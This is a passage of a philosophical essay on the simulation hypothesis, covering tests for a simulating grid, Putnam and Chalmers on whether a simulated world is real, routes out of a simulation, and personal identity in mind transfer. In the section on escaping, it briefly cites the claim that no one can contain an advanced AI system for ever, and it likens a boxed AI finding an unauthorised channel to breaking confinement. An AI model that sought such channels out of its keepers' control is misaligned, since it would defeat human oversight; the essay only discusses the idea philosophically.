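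Faizal and colleagues add two related theorems. Alfred Tarski showed that such a system can't define truth for its own statements. Gregory Chaitin showed that it can't prove of any particular string of digits that the string's complexity exceeds a certain limit. (They state Chaitin's result too strongly, as if every sufficiently complex statement were undecidable. The statement that some enormous random number equals itself is very complex, but anyone can prove it.)

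They infer that a complete account of nature needs an "external truth predicate", which certifies truths that no algorithm could list. A simulation only runs an algorithm, so it could reproduce just the part of physics that follows mechanically from the axioms. They conclude that the simulation hypothesis is "logically impossible rather than merely implausible".

In *Provability vs. Execution*, a short comment from that December, Redden (2025) replies that they have confused proving things about a world with running one. Redden's example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which consists of a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. No algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will eventually settle down. But a cheap laptop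 can run any of these patterns, because it only has to count neighbours to work out the next step.

Undecidability would prevent a simulation only if the physical process that carries the world from one moment to the next involved solving an undecidable problem. Computer scientists call this hypercomputation, and nobody has found an example in nature. Faizal and colleagues cite proofs that no algorithm can decide, in general, whether a quantum system will reach thermal equilibrium. Those proofs concern idealised systems of unlimited size, and a real cup of tea can cool without a solution to the general problem.

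Redden's comment was a personal project, but its central point is correct, and Faizal and colleagues have only a weak answer to it. They say that nature contains their truth predicate, just as it turned out to contain the curved geometry that Einstein used to describe gravity. But physicists accept curved geometry because they measured its effects. In *Gödel's undecidability theorems and the search for a theory of everything* (2023), the physicist Claus Kiefer draws a more modest conclusion from Gödel, that we can never decide whether a given theory is the final one unless space-time is made of discrete pieces. That limit wouldn't stop a simulator, who can run a program without knowing everything that is true of it.

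### Could a universe simulate itself?

Wolpert's *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2025) starts from the opposite assumption, that a computer could in principle calculate anything we can measure. He notes that nobody has proposed an experiment with a fully specified starting point whose result a computer could not calculate. If the assumption is true, no experiment can rule out that a program produces all our measurements.

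Roughly speaking, one universe simulates another if it contains a computer that can calculate the other universe's later states from a description of it at one time. Wolpert shows that this is possible under two conditions. The simulated universe must be computable, meaning that a Turing machine (an idealised computer that never runs out of memory) could calculate how it develops. And the simulating universe must be able to contain a computer that can run any program. The two universes may have quite different laws.

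A universe that meets both conditions can simulate itself. This looks impossible at first, because the computer is part of the universe. It seems to need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of that description, and so on for ever. Wolpert gets round this with a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which implies that a program can reconstruct its own code and then compute with it. Instructions in English can do something similar:

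Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

If you follow the instruction, you get an exact copy of the whole line, although the line doesn't contain a copy of itself. In the same way, Wolpert's computer can generate the description it needs.

If we built such a computer, the simulated universe would include a copy of it running the same simulation, and so on without end. After a while the simulation would fall behind, so you might look at the screen and see yourself at an earlier time, looking at a screen. The person on the screen could not notice the delay.

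Wolpert's result shows that a simulation doesn't logically have to be cruder than the world that runs it. This undercuts a common reason for thinking that deeply nested simulations would hardly be worth living in. In a universe that simulates itself, every level has the same laws and the same amount of detail, but deeper levels run more slowly when measured from outside. If each level ran at a tenth of the speed of the one outside it, what people in the tenth simulation down experienced as an ordinary second would take 10¹⁰ seconds in base reality, or about 317 years.

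Wolpert's result doesn't contradict Vazza, because Wolpert deliberately ignores the physical limits on computers in our universe. He assumes computers can always add more memory, which ours presumably can't. If base reality doesn't last for ever, its most deeply nested simulations will cover little simulated time before it ends. His result also doesn't undermine Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard's calculation that nesting makes simulated people rarer, because they were counting how many people a limited computer could support.

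Wolpert also finds limits on what anyone could learn about simulations. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it computes a given function. So there is no general way to tell whether a program simulates a particular universe, even if you have its code. He describes a simulation that runs in encrypted form, which only someone with the key could understand. If our simulators lost the key, our lives would go on as usual, but nobody outside could observe them.

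### Looking for a grid

Other physicists have looked for signs that we are simulated. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) borrow a technique from nuclear physics. Physicists already simulate the force that holds nuclei together by replacing continuous space with a grid of points. These simulations cover patches of space a few femtometres wide (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres, and a proton is a little under two femtometres across). Beane and colleagues ask what we would see if our simulators had used the same technique, with a cubic grid, for the whole universe.

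A cubic grid has preferred directions, because a particle moving along a row of points is in a different situation from one moving diagonally. For a massless particle with energy E and momentum k, the rule on a simple grid is

sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bk_x/2) + sin²(bk_y/2) + sin²(bk_z/2),

where b is the distance between neighbouring points, in units that set ħ and c to 1. When bk is small, the direction hardly matters. At bk = 0.02, a particle moving along the diagonal of a cube has about one part in 90,000 more energy than a particle with the same momentum moving along an edge. At bk = 2, it has about 10% more. The most energetic particles are therefore the likeliest to reveal a grid.

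Standard physics predicts a limit on the energy of cosmic rays, which are particles that reach us from space. Protons above about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts collide with the radiation that fills space and lose energy on the way, as *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) explains. A grid would impose its own limit of roughly 1/b, where b is the distance between its points. Since we observe cosmic rays of about 10²⁰ electronvolts (10¹¹ GeV), the grid's limit can't be much lower than that. Beane and colleagues conclude that the points can be no more than about 10⁻¹² femtometres apart, around a trillionth of the width of a proton. The magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, gives a bound nearly 3,000 times weaker.

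If the spacing is close to the bound, the most energetic cosmic rays should arrive in a pattern that reflects the shape of the cubes. If it is much smaller, the radiation leaves the particles with too little energy for the grid to affect them, and we would see nothing unusual.

Beane and colleagues assume that the simulators used the kind of grid that takes the least computing power. Physicists routinely improve their own grids in ways that remove most of the distortion, and Beane and colleagues acknowledge that only the very earliest universe simulations would be likely to lack such improvements. They add that the grid spacing can't be zero as long as the simulators' resources are finite, so in principle we might always be able to discover the simulators. Bostrom doubts that simulators would use a uniform grid at all, because covering the whole observable universe with one would be extraordinarily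 wasteful. He expects them to generate convincing impressions from a rough model of each person's surroundings.

Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues (2017), in *On testing the simulation theory*, assume that the simulators save effort in this way and propose a test for it. They start from the double-slit experiment, in which particles pass through two slits and build up a striped pattern on a screen, as waves would. If a detector records which slit each particle goes through, the stripes disappear. In standard quantum mechanics, this happens whether or not anyone reads the record. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a simulator with limited resources would, like a video game, determine what happened only when the information becomes available to a person. To test this, one could let the detector run, destroy its records before anyone could see them, and check whether the stripes come back.

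If the stripes came back, physicists would have to rethink quantum mechanics, but they wouldn't have to conclude that we are simulated. The result would fit equally well with the old suggestion that conscious observers make quantum systems settle into a definite state. If the stripes stayed away, as standard theory predicts, we could still be simulated, because the simulators might have programmed the detectors to work like everything else.

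### Simulators who can edit and rewind

If a laboratory did find a cubic pattern in its cosmic-ray data, the simulators might want to hide it. Bostrom describes several ways they could. They could change the readings in the data files before anyone opened them. If somebody had already seen the pattern, they could edit her brain so that she forgot it or never found it odd. Or they could stop the program, return to a copy saved before the experiment, fix the fault and run that part of history again.

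Editing would be laborious if the news had spread, because the simulators would have to deal with every email and every witness. Rewinding to a copy saved before the discovery would avoid this, since the restored physicists would have no memory of it to erase. This works for wholly simulated people, whose brains are part of the saved copy. An immersed person's brain would keep the memory after the rewind, so the simulators would have to operate on her separately.

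Bostrom is sceptical of claims to have seen glitches. Hallucination, faulty memory and fraud would produce such reports whether or not we live in a simulation, and competent simulators would leave few real glitches to report. He points out that even our own brains usually stop us noticing that we are dreaming, however absurd the dream.

So a failed search is only weak evidence that we are not simulated. Suppose your credence in being simulated is 0.2, and you think that one simulated world in a hundred would have a visible grid. If physicists search thoroughly and find no grid, your credence should fall only to about 0.198, because they have ruled out only the simulations with a visible grid.

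How much a successful search would tell us depends on how likely a visible grid is in a simulated world compared with an unsimulated one. Suppose your credence that we live in a simulation is 0.2, and you put the chance of seeing a grid in a simulated world at one in a hundred. If you put the chance in an unsimulated world at one in 10,000, finding a grid should raise your credence to about 0.96. If you put it at one in a hundred as well, your credence shouldn't change. But if Bostrom is right that simulators would almost never let a grid show, the chance in a simulated world might be only one in a million. With the chance in an unsimulated world at one in 10,000, finding a grid should then lower your credence to about 0.0025, because the grid would be much more likely to be natural than a simulator's mistake.

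A message from the simulators would be much better evidence. Bostrom imagines a window popping up in front of you with a message that you are living in a computer simulation and a link for more information. The physicists Stephen Hsu and Anthony Zee have suggested that a creator could write a message into the radiation left over from the Big Bang, where every civilisation could read it. But we would get such evidence only if the simulators wanted us to know, and no experiment can force them to tell us. They might also shut down a simulation whose inhabitants found out.

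Ordinary discoveries can still shift the probabilities because they bear on Bostrom's other two propositions. If we came close to technological maturity without meeting any hazard that seemed likely to destroy us, the first proposition would become less likely, and we would have more reason to think we are simulated. Learning that nobody could keep a planet-sized computer cool enough to run would have the opposite effect.

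## If we are simulated, is our world unreal?

Two philosophers give reasons not to conclude that your hands, your house and your home town never existed, even if Bostrom's window popped up in front of you and you believed its message. Someone who did draw that conclusion might want to get out to somewhere real. Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that someone who had spent her whole life as a brain in a vat could not truthfully say that she was one. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003), Chalmers argues that she could, but that her hands and her house would still be real.

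### Could you say that you were in a vat?

Putnam's argument rests on a view about how words get their reference, which he had supported earlier with a thought experiment. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and behaves like water in everyday life. Oscar, on Earth, and his double, on Twin Earth, each point at a glass and say "That is water". Neither knows any chemistry, and nothing going on inside them is different. But Putnam thinks that Oscar is talking about H₂O and his double about XYZ, and that this was already true of such speakers in 1750, before chemists could tell the liquids apart. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* explains, what a word refers to depends partly on the objects and other speakers its user has had contact with.

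In *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam applied this to a brain that has always been in a vat, with a computer supplying all its experiences. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A word refers to a kind of thing only if the speaker has the right sort of causal contact with things of that kind, either directly or through other speakers.
2. A lifelong brain in a vat has had no such contact with real vats. Everything she has ever called a "vat" belonged to the world that the computer presents to her.
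3. Her word "vat" therefore doesn't refer to real vats. If it refers to anything, it refers to the simulated ones.
4. In the simulated world she has a body and walks around, and she isn't in a simulated vat. So when she says "I am a brain in a vat", her sentence is false.
5. If you have never been in a vat, the same sentence is false when you say it.
6. So whether you have always been in a vat or never have, your sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false.

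The argument depends heavily on what counts as the right sort of contact in its first step. The real vat does affect her, since it keeps her brain alive. Contact also isn't always enough to give a word a reference. Chalmers mentions "phlogiston", the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off. They had plenty of contact with flames and gases, but there was no phlogiston for the word to refer to.

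Even if every step of Putnam's argument is right, it is hard to feel reassured. To conclude that you are not in a vat because your sentence "I am in a vat" is false, you have to know what the sentence means. If meaning depends on your surroundings, and you are unsure about your surroundings, you may not know what it means. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, describes this as a widespread response to Putnam and rejects it, because he thinks we can know what our words mean even if a causal theory of reference is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* concludes that it is still far from clear what Putnam's argument proves.

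The argument proves less about the brain's predicament than it seems to. A scientist standing beside the vat can accurately describe the brain's situation. If the brain's own sentence, "I am a brain in a vat," is false, that is only because its language has no word for the thing it is in.

### What she can still say and want

The argument doesn't apply to anyone whose brain was put in a vat recently. Suppose scientists removed your brain last night while you slept, put it in a vat and connected it to a computer. You grew up in a world with real vats, so your word "vat" still refers to them. If you say this morning that you are a brain in a vat, you are right.

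A lifelong brain in a vat could also describe her situation without using the word "vat". Chalmers distinguishes "the Matrix", the particular system in the film, from "a matrix", his term for any artificial computer simulation of a world. You could be in a matrix, but not in the Matrix, because that is a fiction within the world you know. Similarly, he calls a person "envatted" if her mind gets its inputs from such a simulation and sends its outputs to it. He thinks words like "computer" and "friend", unlike "water", keep the same reference whatever the speaker's surroundings, so the lifelong brain can correctly say "I am envatted".

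You can refer to something by description without having encountered it. "The tallest person alive in 1750" refers to somebody, though nobody knows who. So someone who suspected that even her word "computer" referred only to the kind of machine she had seen could instead say "whatever computes our world", or just "whatever causes my experiences". A wholly simulated person has no brain in a vat, but she can use the same descriptions to refer to the machine that runs her.

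Chalmers thinks that spatial words such as "out", like the word "water", get their reference from the speaker's own world. When a simulated person wants to get out of her house, she wants to go through the door into a simulated street. No route through her space leads to the simulators' laboratory. But she can still express a wish to leave the simulation in terms of causes, by wanting her experiences to come from the world that contains the machine running hers. She can want this while knowing nothing else about that world, just as someone adopted at birth can want to meet her biological parents without knowing who they are.

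She would be confused, however, if she wanted to get out to see real trees. If Putnam is right about reference, "tree" in her language refers to the trees she has seen all her life. Whatever grows outside the laboratory would be something else, and she might need a new word for it.

### Tables made of bits

Chalmers goes further than Putnam. He argues that if you have always been in a simulation of a whole world, you have discovered something surprising about what tables are made of, but you have no reason to think there aren't any. For a lifelong immersed person, he breaks the simulation hypothesis into three claims:

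- beings outside our space and time created the physical world;
- physical processes consist of computation, at a level below the particles that physicists study;
- our minds lie outside the physical world but interact with it.

None of these claims implies that tables don't exist. Many religious people believe the first. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin proposed that the universe is fundamentally a kind of computer, and Descartes believed something like the third claim. The third doesn't apply to a wholly simulated person, since her mind is part of the program. The other two are compatible with her having real hands and furniture. When physicists developed quantum mechanics, they found that chairs are very strange at the smallest scales, but people didn't conclude that chairs were unreal.

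A critic might accept that a created world could be made of bits, but deny that a simulation is such a world. Perhaps it contains bits and no tables. Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+*, answers with an argument about photons, the particles of light:

1. Photons are whatever plays the role of photons.
2. If we are in a simulation, digital entities play that role.
3. So if we are in a simulation, photons are digital entities.

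The first premise expresses *structuralism* about physics, the view that physical theories describe how things affect and relate to one another and leave open what those things are in themselves. For example, an object with more mass is harder to push and attracts other objects more strongly, but physics doesn't describe what mass is apart from these effects. If a simulation has a part for every particle, and those parts affect one another in the same pattern as the particles would, a theory that describes only the pattern is true of the simulation too.

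For a simulated world to be real, events inside the computer must really cause other events. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus agreed that most beliefs of people in the Matrix would be true, but thought their beliefs about causes, such as that germs cause disease, might be false. Chalmers replies that a virtual germ really does cause a virtual disease, because one set of states in the machine brings about another. He also requires that somebody perceive something through the program. Otherwise, it is just a simulation.

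This helps with Searle's simulated rainstorm, which leaves *us* dry because our word "rain" refers to water falling from clouds. A woman who has always lived inside the simulation would get wet, because in her language "rain" and "wet" both refer to things that the program produces. In the same way, if you aren't simulated, a simulated person's hands aren't hands in your sense. If you are simulated, hands have always been digital, and yours are real hands. Chalmers applies this to Neo, whose body in the pod is bald. Before Neo leaves the Matrix, he is right to think that he has hair, and the child who tells him "There is no spoon" is wrong.

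Chalmers argues that a person who thinks they are out walking in the sun can be right even if their brain is in a dark laboratory. Whether they are right depends on the world their mind perceives and acts in, wherever the mind itself may be. If Descartes had been correct that our minds are outside space, people could still have gone for walks in the sun, though no sunlight would ever have fallen on a mind.

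Chalmers argues that a simulated person's ordinary beliefs would mostly be true. He is more cautious about whether they would count as knowledge, but he is inclined to think they would if ours do in an unsimulated world. He doesn't think any of us can know that we are not simulated.

### Is a digital table really a table?

A table has four legs under a flat top. In a computer simulating the table, the bits for the legs might be on one chip and the bits for the top on another, with no part of the machine shaped like a table. The philosopher Terence Horgan objects on roughly these grounds. According to Chalmers in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Horgan thinks that experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties, and that a brain in a vat is wrong to attribute them to the things it perceives.

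Chalmers answers by comparing space with colour. When you look at an apple, its redness seems to be a simple quality spread over the skin. Scientists found only physical properties that make the apple look that way, but we still call it red. Chalmers describes this as a fall from Eden, where things would have had colour and position exactly as they appear to. Einstein's physics then brought a similar fall for space, by showing that the distance between two objects depends on how the person measuring it is moving. Some physicists suspect that space itself arises from something that isn't spatial. Yet Chalmers remarks that the basketball player Michael Jordan is still over six feet tall. If we are simulated, we lack Edenic space, but we seem to lack it even if we aren't.

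Horgan accepts a two-level account of colour but rejects one for space. That position is hard to defend without explaining why digital relations could never count as spatial, and Chalmers finds Horgan's explanation unclear. But Chalmers has to defend the claim that space is whatever plays the role of space, and the philosopher Christopher Peacocke has a good example against it. He describes a two-dimensional world in which sounds affect only other sounds close to them in pitch. Pitch then works like a third dimension, but it seems wrong to say that a high note is in a different place from a low one.

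Chalmers asks what we would say if differences in pitch turned out to have been causing all our experiences of height. He thinks we would say that we had discovered what height is, and this seems right. He admits that the answer is less clear if pitch causes no spatial experiences and only affects how things move and interact. His defence of simulated space is therefore most convincing if the role of space includes causing spatial experiences, as it would in a simulation with people in it.

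Other people are a harder case than tables. There is little doubt that something is a table if it supports your plate and bruises your shin, but something that laughs at your jokes and visits you in hospital without feeling anything is not a friend in the full sense. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that many simulations might each contain only one conscious person, perhaps because simulators wanted to avoid creating others who would suffer. Chalmers agrees that structure alone doesn't rule this out, since he is a structuralist about the physical world but not about consciousness. He thinks we are unlikely to be in such a simulation because each contains only one conscious person, which is much the same reason Bostrom gives.

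### What if the simulation is small?

So far the simulation has covered a whole world and the person's whole life. Chalmers accepts that other arrangements would make many of our beliefs false, and that different arrangements would falsify different ones:

| Your situation | Your surroundings | Your past | Distant places |
|---|---|---|---|
| You have always lived in a simulated world | Mostly right | Mostly right | Mostly right |
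| Somebody connected you to one yesterday | Mostly wrong | Mostly right | Mostly right |
| You and your simulated world began today, memories included | Mostly right | Mostly wrong | Mostly right |
| You have always lived in a simulation of one city | Mostly right | Mostly right | Mostly wrong |

In his example of the second case, you seem to fly to Las Vegas and sit down in a casino, but your body is in a laboratory in Tucson. Your belief that you are in Las Vegas is false, because you learned the name in the outside world and it still refers to the city there. Someone who has always lived in the simulation could sit beside you in the casino and correctly believe that they are in Las Vegas.

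Bostrom's ancestor simulations don't quite fit the first row either, because they fill in microscopic detail only when somebody observes it. Chalmers thinks that people in a simulation without microscopic physics would be right about tables but could be wrong about what tables are made of. Physicists there would therefore have more false beliefs than most people.

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, thinks the danger is much greater than this. His credence that we are simulated is only 0.1% to 1%. But if we are, he says, we should take seriously the possibility that our world is catastrophically small, meaning that many of the people, places and past events we take for granted never existed. He mentions 10%, 50% and 90% as possible credences for this, given that we are simulated.

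In one of his examples, only a single city exists. Anyone who travels past its edge disappears, then comes back with false memories of a trip. In another, the world began on 1 April 2024 with its fossils, old buildings and childhood memories in place. Or the world might consist of a few dozen people listening to a philosophy talk. If some of them checked the sports results on their phones, the simulators would only have to invent results for a few minutes.

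In *Reality+*, Chalmers had argued that such worlds are less simple than a large one, because a large simulation needs only a few laws and can run by itself. Schwitzgebel answers that a planet is simpler than a city only in its laws. It contains far more people and events, and takes more computing power to simulate. Simulators interested in one city might save computing power by faking the rest and repairing any inconsistencies afterwards.

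Chalmers replied that the rest is hard to fake. Suppose he is in New York and remembers a long video call with Schwitzgebel in California. To produce Schwitzgebel's half of the conversation, the computer needs something close to a simulation of Schwitzgebel. Schwitzgebel will talk about his own friends and colleagues, some of whom will appear on other people's screens, and before long the program is simulating billions of people. Chalmers therefore doubts that there is a natural stopping point between a tiny simulation, such as one person thinking in a room for a few minutes, and a simulation of most of the Earth.

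Simulators could avoid this work by tampering with people's memories so that nobody noticed a crudely simulated friend. Chalmers sets that aside as mind control, which would threaten our beliefs whether or not we were in a simulation. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help much in practice, since Bostrom expects simulators to edit the minds of wholly simulated people when they need to.

Schwitzgebel and Chalmers also disagree about how many simulated people are in small simulations. If there are a million one-person simulations for every simulation of a billion people, there are still a thousand people in large simulations for each person in a tiny one. Schwitzgebel thinks small simulations need so few resources that there could be enough of them to outweigh this. Chalmers says he already allowed for this by assuming a million-to-one ratio, and that most simulated people are in large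 simulations unless tiny ones are about a billion times as common.

Most simulated people might be in tiny simulations, such as one person simulated for ten minutes. If simulating brains takes most of the computation, as Bostrom estimates, the computation needed to simulate a billion people for 50 years could instead run that tiny simulation about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ times. If simulators used just a millionth as much computation on tiny simulations as on a large one, they could run 2.6 billion of them, which would hold more people than the large simulation. But those people would have only a millionth as many minutes of experience in total as the people in the large simulation. Your credence that you are in a tiny simulation then depends on whether you should count people or minutes.

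Chalmers tentatively favours large simulations, but he gives small ones at least a 10% chance if we are simulated. Schwitzgebel would count that as substantial, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Someone who suspects, because of Bostrom's argument, that she is simulated also has a particular reason to side with Chalmers, since her past would have happened inside the same ancestor simulation.

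### Deceived, or only shut in

If a simulated world is an illusion, a lifelong inhabitant is like one of Plato's prisoners. Nearly everything she believes is false, and she is confined largely by being deceived. If Chalmers is right that the simulated world is real, she is more like someone who has spent her life on an island without hearing of the mainland. She knows her way around a real place, and is wrong only if she thinks there is nothing else. Chalmers makes a similar comparison with some cosmologists' suggestion that our universe came out of a black hole in another one. If they are right, the Moon and other familiar things still exist, but reality is much bigger than most people think.

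The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that an artificial intelligence might have built our world to deceive us. Chalmers answers that simulators can intend to deceive people and fail. He says that if the machines in *The Matrix* believe they have tricked humans into thinking that tables exist, the machines have made a philosophical mistake. They could still lie to people about particular things, as governments do.

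The islander might resent her keepers even if they had never lied to her. Schwitzgebel points out that simulators could probably have given Hitler a heart attack without anyone suspecting a miracle. Either they had no way to intervene, which would be a terrible design for a world full of suffering people, or they chose not to. He thinks this makes our world worse than an unsimulated one with the same suffering, just as a child's death is worse if it results from murder or neglect than from an unforeseeable accident. Chalmers replies that this is a problem for any creator, including a god, and that we already know how much suffering there is. He suspects that our creator, if we have one, is morally imperfect at best. Learning that we are simulated might make us fear that the world could suddenly end, but it might also give us some hope of an afterlife.

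In a small simulation, a person could be both shut in and deceived. Chalmers compares it to *The Truman Show*, a 1998 film about a man whose home town is a television set full of actors. Truman is right about the chairs in front of him and wrong about almost everything further away. Chalmers thinks we would soon adjust if we learned that we had always lived in a matrix, but might go insane if we learned that we had always lived like Truman. If Truman gets out, he has to give up much of what he believed about his life, whereas the islander can keep most of her beliefs and add the mainland to them.

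## What would count as escaping?

Truman leaves his television set through a door in the painted sky. A simulated world may have no wall to put a door in, so it is less obvious what getting out of one would involve. Yampolskiy (2022), in *Hacking the Simulation*, describes a series of stages:

1. You suspect that your world is simulated.
2. You find evidence, perhaps a glitch that you can reproduce.
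3. You use the glitch to learn about the outside world, and perhaps to read the program that runs your own.
4. You change how the simulation behaves, or send information out of it.
5. You make contact with the simulators.
6. You transfer your mind to a machine in the outside world, probably with a very different body.

After that, he thinks, you might gain some control over the outside world and even over the simulators. (His argument that we could probably get out, because nobody can contain an advanced AI system for ever, is a separate matter.)

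Stages 1 to 3 are about knowing, stages 4 and 5 are about influencing, and only stage 6 is about leaving. Yampolskiy applies the word "escape" to all six, starting with "trivially suspecting" that we are simulated. That use is too broad, because it implies that anyone persuaded by Bostrom's argument has already begun to escape. Knowing that we are simulated could free us from deception, but we would still be inside the simulation.

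It is harder to say whether influencing the outside world would count as escaping. A boxed AI system that found a channel its keepers hadn't allowed would have broken its confinement without going anywhere. Similarly, if simulated people sent unauthorised messages to the outside, their simulators could reasonably say that something had got out, even though the people themselves would still be living where they were before.

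One of Yampolskiy's own examples shows the difference between influencing an outside world and leaving one's own. Researchers gave a goldfish a vehicle that it could steer over dry land. He describes the fish as essentially escaping from its watery universe, but it drives the vehicle from inside a tank of water.

To escape a simulation, the person inside has to leave it, though not necessarily by travelling anywhere. Chalmers defines being in a simulation by what your senses and actions are connected to, so you leave when they are connected instead to the world that contains the computer running the simulation.

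### Changing the connection

*Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) describes a harness that would make this easy. It controls everything you sense, measures everything you do, and puts you in a simulated "central station" with doorways that open onto real places. When you step through one, the harness switches its link from the simulation to a robot waiting on the other side, and you carry on walking in the robot's body while your own body stays where it was.

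An immersed person like Neo needs only a switch of this kind, back to the eyes and limbs she already has. The person who wakes up is clearly the one who was in the simulation, because she has had the same brain throughout. Yampolskiy suggests that shutting down the simulation might be enough to send immersed people back, which assumes their bodies can manage without the equipment. He adds in a footnote that dying would also work, but nothing supports this idea. A shutdown would end a wholly simulated person's existence, so it is odd that Yampolskiy also calls it an "ultimate form of escaping".

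Some immersed people might have no body to go back to. The roboticist Moravec expects that people who spend most of their lives in remote or virtual bodies will eventually give up their own bodies and keep only their brains, on life support. As the brain fails, they might replace it bit by bit with electronics. Someone who had done this would have no living tissue left but could still switch between a simulated body and a robot, because the machine running her mind would be separate from the simulation.

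This suggests a way out for Guy, the background character in *Free Guy*. Engineers could leave his program where it is, send pictures from a robot's cameras to his simulated optic nerves, and use the signals from his simulated brain to move the robot's limbs. Yampolskiy mentions a similar experiment on a tiny scale, in which a computer model of a worm's 302 neurons controlled a Lego robot. By Chalmers's definition, Guy would then be out of the game without having been copied.

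He would not be free of the company that made the game, though, because his mind would still be running on its computer. The company could pause him, edit his memories or cut the link to the robot. He would be safe from that only if his program ran on a different machine, which again raises the question of whether the person who got out would be Guy.

### One Guy in a robot and another in the game

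Suppose that, with Guy's agreement, the engineers make an exact copy of his program and start it on a computer inside a robot. They leave the game running. The Guy in the robot sees a laboratory and is delighted that the transfer worked. The Guy in the game is still standing in the bank where he works and thinks it failed. Both remember agreeing to the transfer, and both feel sure that they are Guy. Has Guy escaped?

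Most philosophers who have written about personal identity since the early twentieth century accept some kind of psychological-continuity view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*. On such a view, a future person is you if he inherits his beliefs, memories and other mental features from you in the right way. Philosophers disagree about whether copying counts. If it does, both men in the example qualify as Guy. But Guy can't be both, because they would then be the same person, and one is looking at a laboratory while the other is looking at a bank.

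Philosophers who hold this kind of view have offered several ways round the problem, and they give different accounts of who escaped.

The most common response is to add a rule against branching, under which a future person is you only if nobody else at that time is also continuous with you. By this rule, neither the original in the game nor the copy outside is Guy, who stopped existing at noon even though nobody touched his program in the game. If the engineers had deleted the original as they started the copy, Guy would have survived and escaped. It is hard to see why leaving the original running should end his existence.

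Others hold that there were two people all along. They shared the same thoughts and body until noon, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Only one of them got out. On this view, nobody died, but when Guy asked "Will I get out?" that morning, two people were asking, so the question had no single answer.

On a closest-continuer view, Guy survives as whichever later person is most closely related to him. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) applies this view to a case in which somebody scans his brain and starts a digital version, DigiDave, while the original, BioDave, lives on. BioDave is closer because he still has Dave's brain. Guy's case is less clear, since both of his successors are programs. The one in the game is probably closer, because he still runs on the same machine and has Guy's body and job. If so, Guy hasn't escaped, but he would have if the engineers had deleted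 the original. Chalmers notes that some people will find it unacceptable for your survival to depend on what happens to somebody else.

On a bodily view, you go where your body or organism goes, whatever happens to your memories. If surgeons moved your brain into another head, you would stay behind with an empty skull. Guy has only ever had a simulated body, and it is still in the bank. So Guy is still in the game, and the robot contains a new person who mistakenly believes he is Guy. Deleting the original would kill Guy and leave only the new person.

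A bodily view may not apply to Guy, however. Many of its supporters are animalists, who hold that human people are biological organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that animalism allows for people who aren't organisms, such as intelligent robots. An animalist could therefore say that Guy is another kind of person, and that animalism doesn't settle what he could survive. If the computer he runs on were instead treated as his body, he would die whenever the company moved the game to a new server, even though nobody in the game could notice.

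The philosopher Derek Parfit accepted the rule against branching, so he would say that Guy is neither man. But he denied that this matters. He thought that if your life is going well, you have reason to want somebody in the future to be psychologically continuous with you. That person is usually you, but doesn't have to be. Suppose surgeons could transplant the two halves of your brain into two different heads. You would have no evident reason to ask them to destroy one half so that the recipient of the other could count as you. In the same way, if it would be good for Guy to wake up in a robot, it can hardly be a disaster that somebody also carries on in the bank.

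On Parfit's view, the transfer succeeds for Guy as he was that morning, but it does nothing for the man in the bank at five past twelve. The man in the robot has inherited nothing from him since noon and is now someone else, so his freedom does not free the man in the bank. Copying people out of a simulation increases the number of free people without reducing the number confined, and each person left behind will remember having hoped to leave.

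Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, has an idea that might console them. He imagines sending a copy of your mind by laser to explore a neutron star while your original body stays at home. If the original stays active, there will be "two separate versions of you" during the trip, but you could merge their memories afterwards. The man in the bank could then remember walking round the laboratory, although he would still be in the bank.

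Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity and 17% a biological one. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that destroys your body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Of the respondents, 38% considered this survival and 31% considered it death. Two thirds of those with a psychological view chose survival, while 70% of those with a biological view chose death.

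In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker (2011) argues that moving a mind into a machine raises no harder problems of identity than the transfers between bodies that philosophers already discuss. That seems right, but it won't reassure Guy, because those problems are unsolved.

### Moving a little at a time

Chalmers is inclined to think that he would survive having his brain scanned, destroyed and recreated in a computer, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it. He is more confident about a gradual transfer. Suppose that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with silicon that works the same way, then another 1% a month later, and so on for 100 months. It is hard to believe that Dave dies in any particular month, and if he doesn't, he is still there at the end.

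Moravec describes an operation of this kind that takes place while you are awake. A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of your brain and writes a program that does the same work. While you hold down a button, the program takes over from that layer, and you check that you feel no difference. The surgeon then connects the program permanently, removes the layer and starts on the next one. By the end your skull is empty, but you haven't lost your train of thought.

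The engineers could do this for Guy by replacing one part of his program at a time with an equivalent part in the robot's computer. They would keep the two machines exchanging signals and delete each old part as its replacement took over. When the last part had moved, they would connect his senses to the robot's cameras. There would never be two Guys, so nobody would be left behind and the rule against branching would not apply.

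A critic can reply that survival comes in degrees, and that Guy is a little less present after each step. Chalmers answers that our brains also replace their matter over the years, so the same reasoning might imply that we are all slowly dying. He then argues that if Dave can survive a transfer that takes years, he should be able to survive one that takes hours or minutes, and it is hard to say why an instant transfer would be different. The best reply, he thinks, is that a person survives because the transfer goes through intermediate stages. Similarly, a ship remains the same ship if its owners replace the planks one by one, but an exact duplicate built all at once is a second ship.

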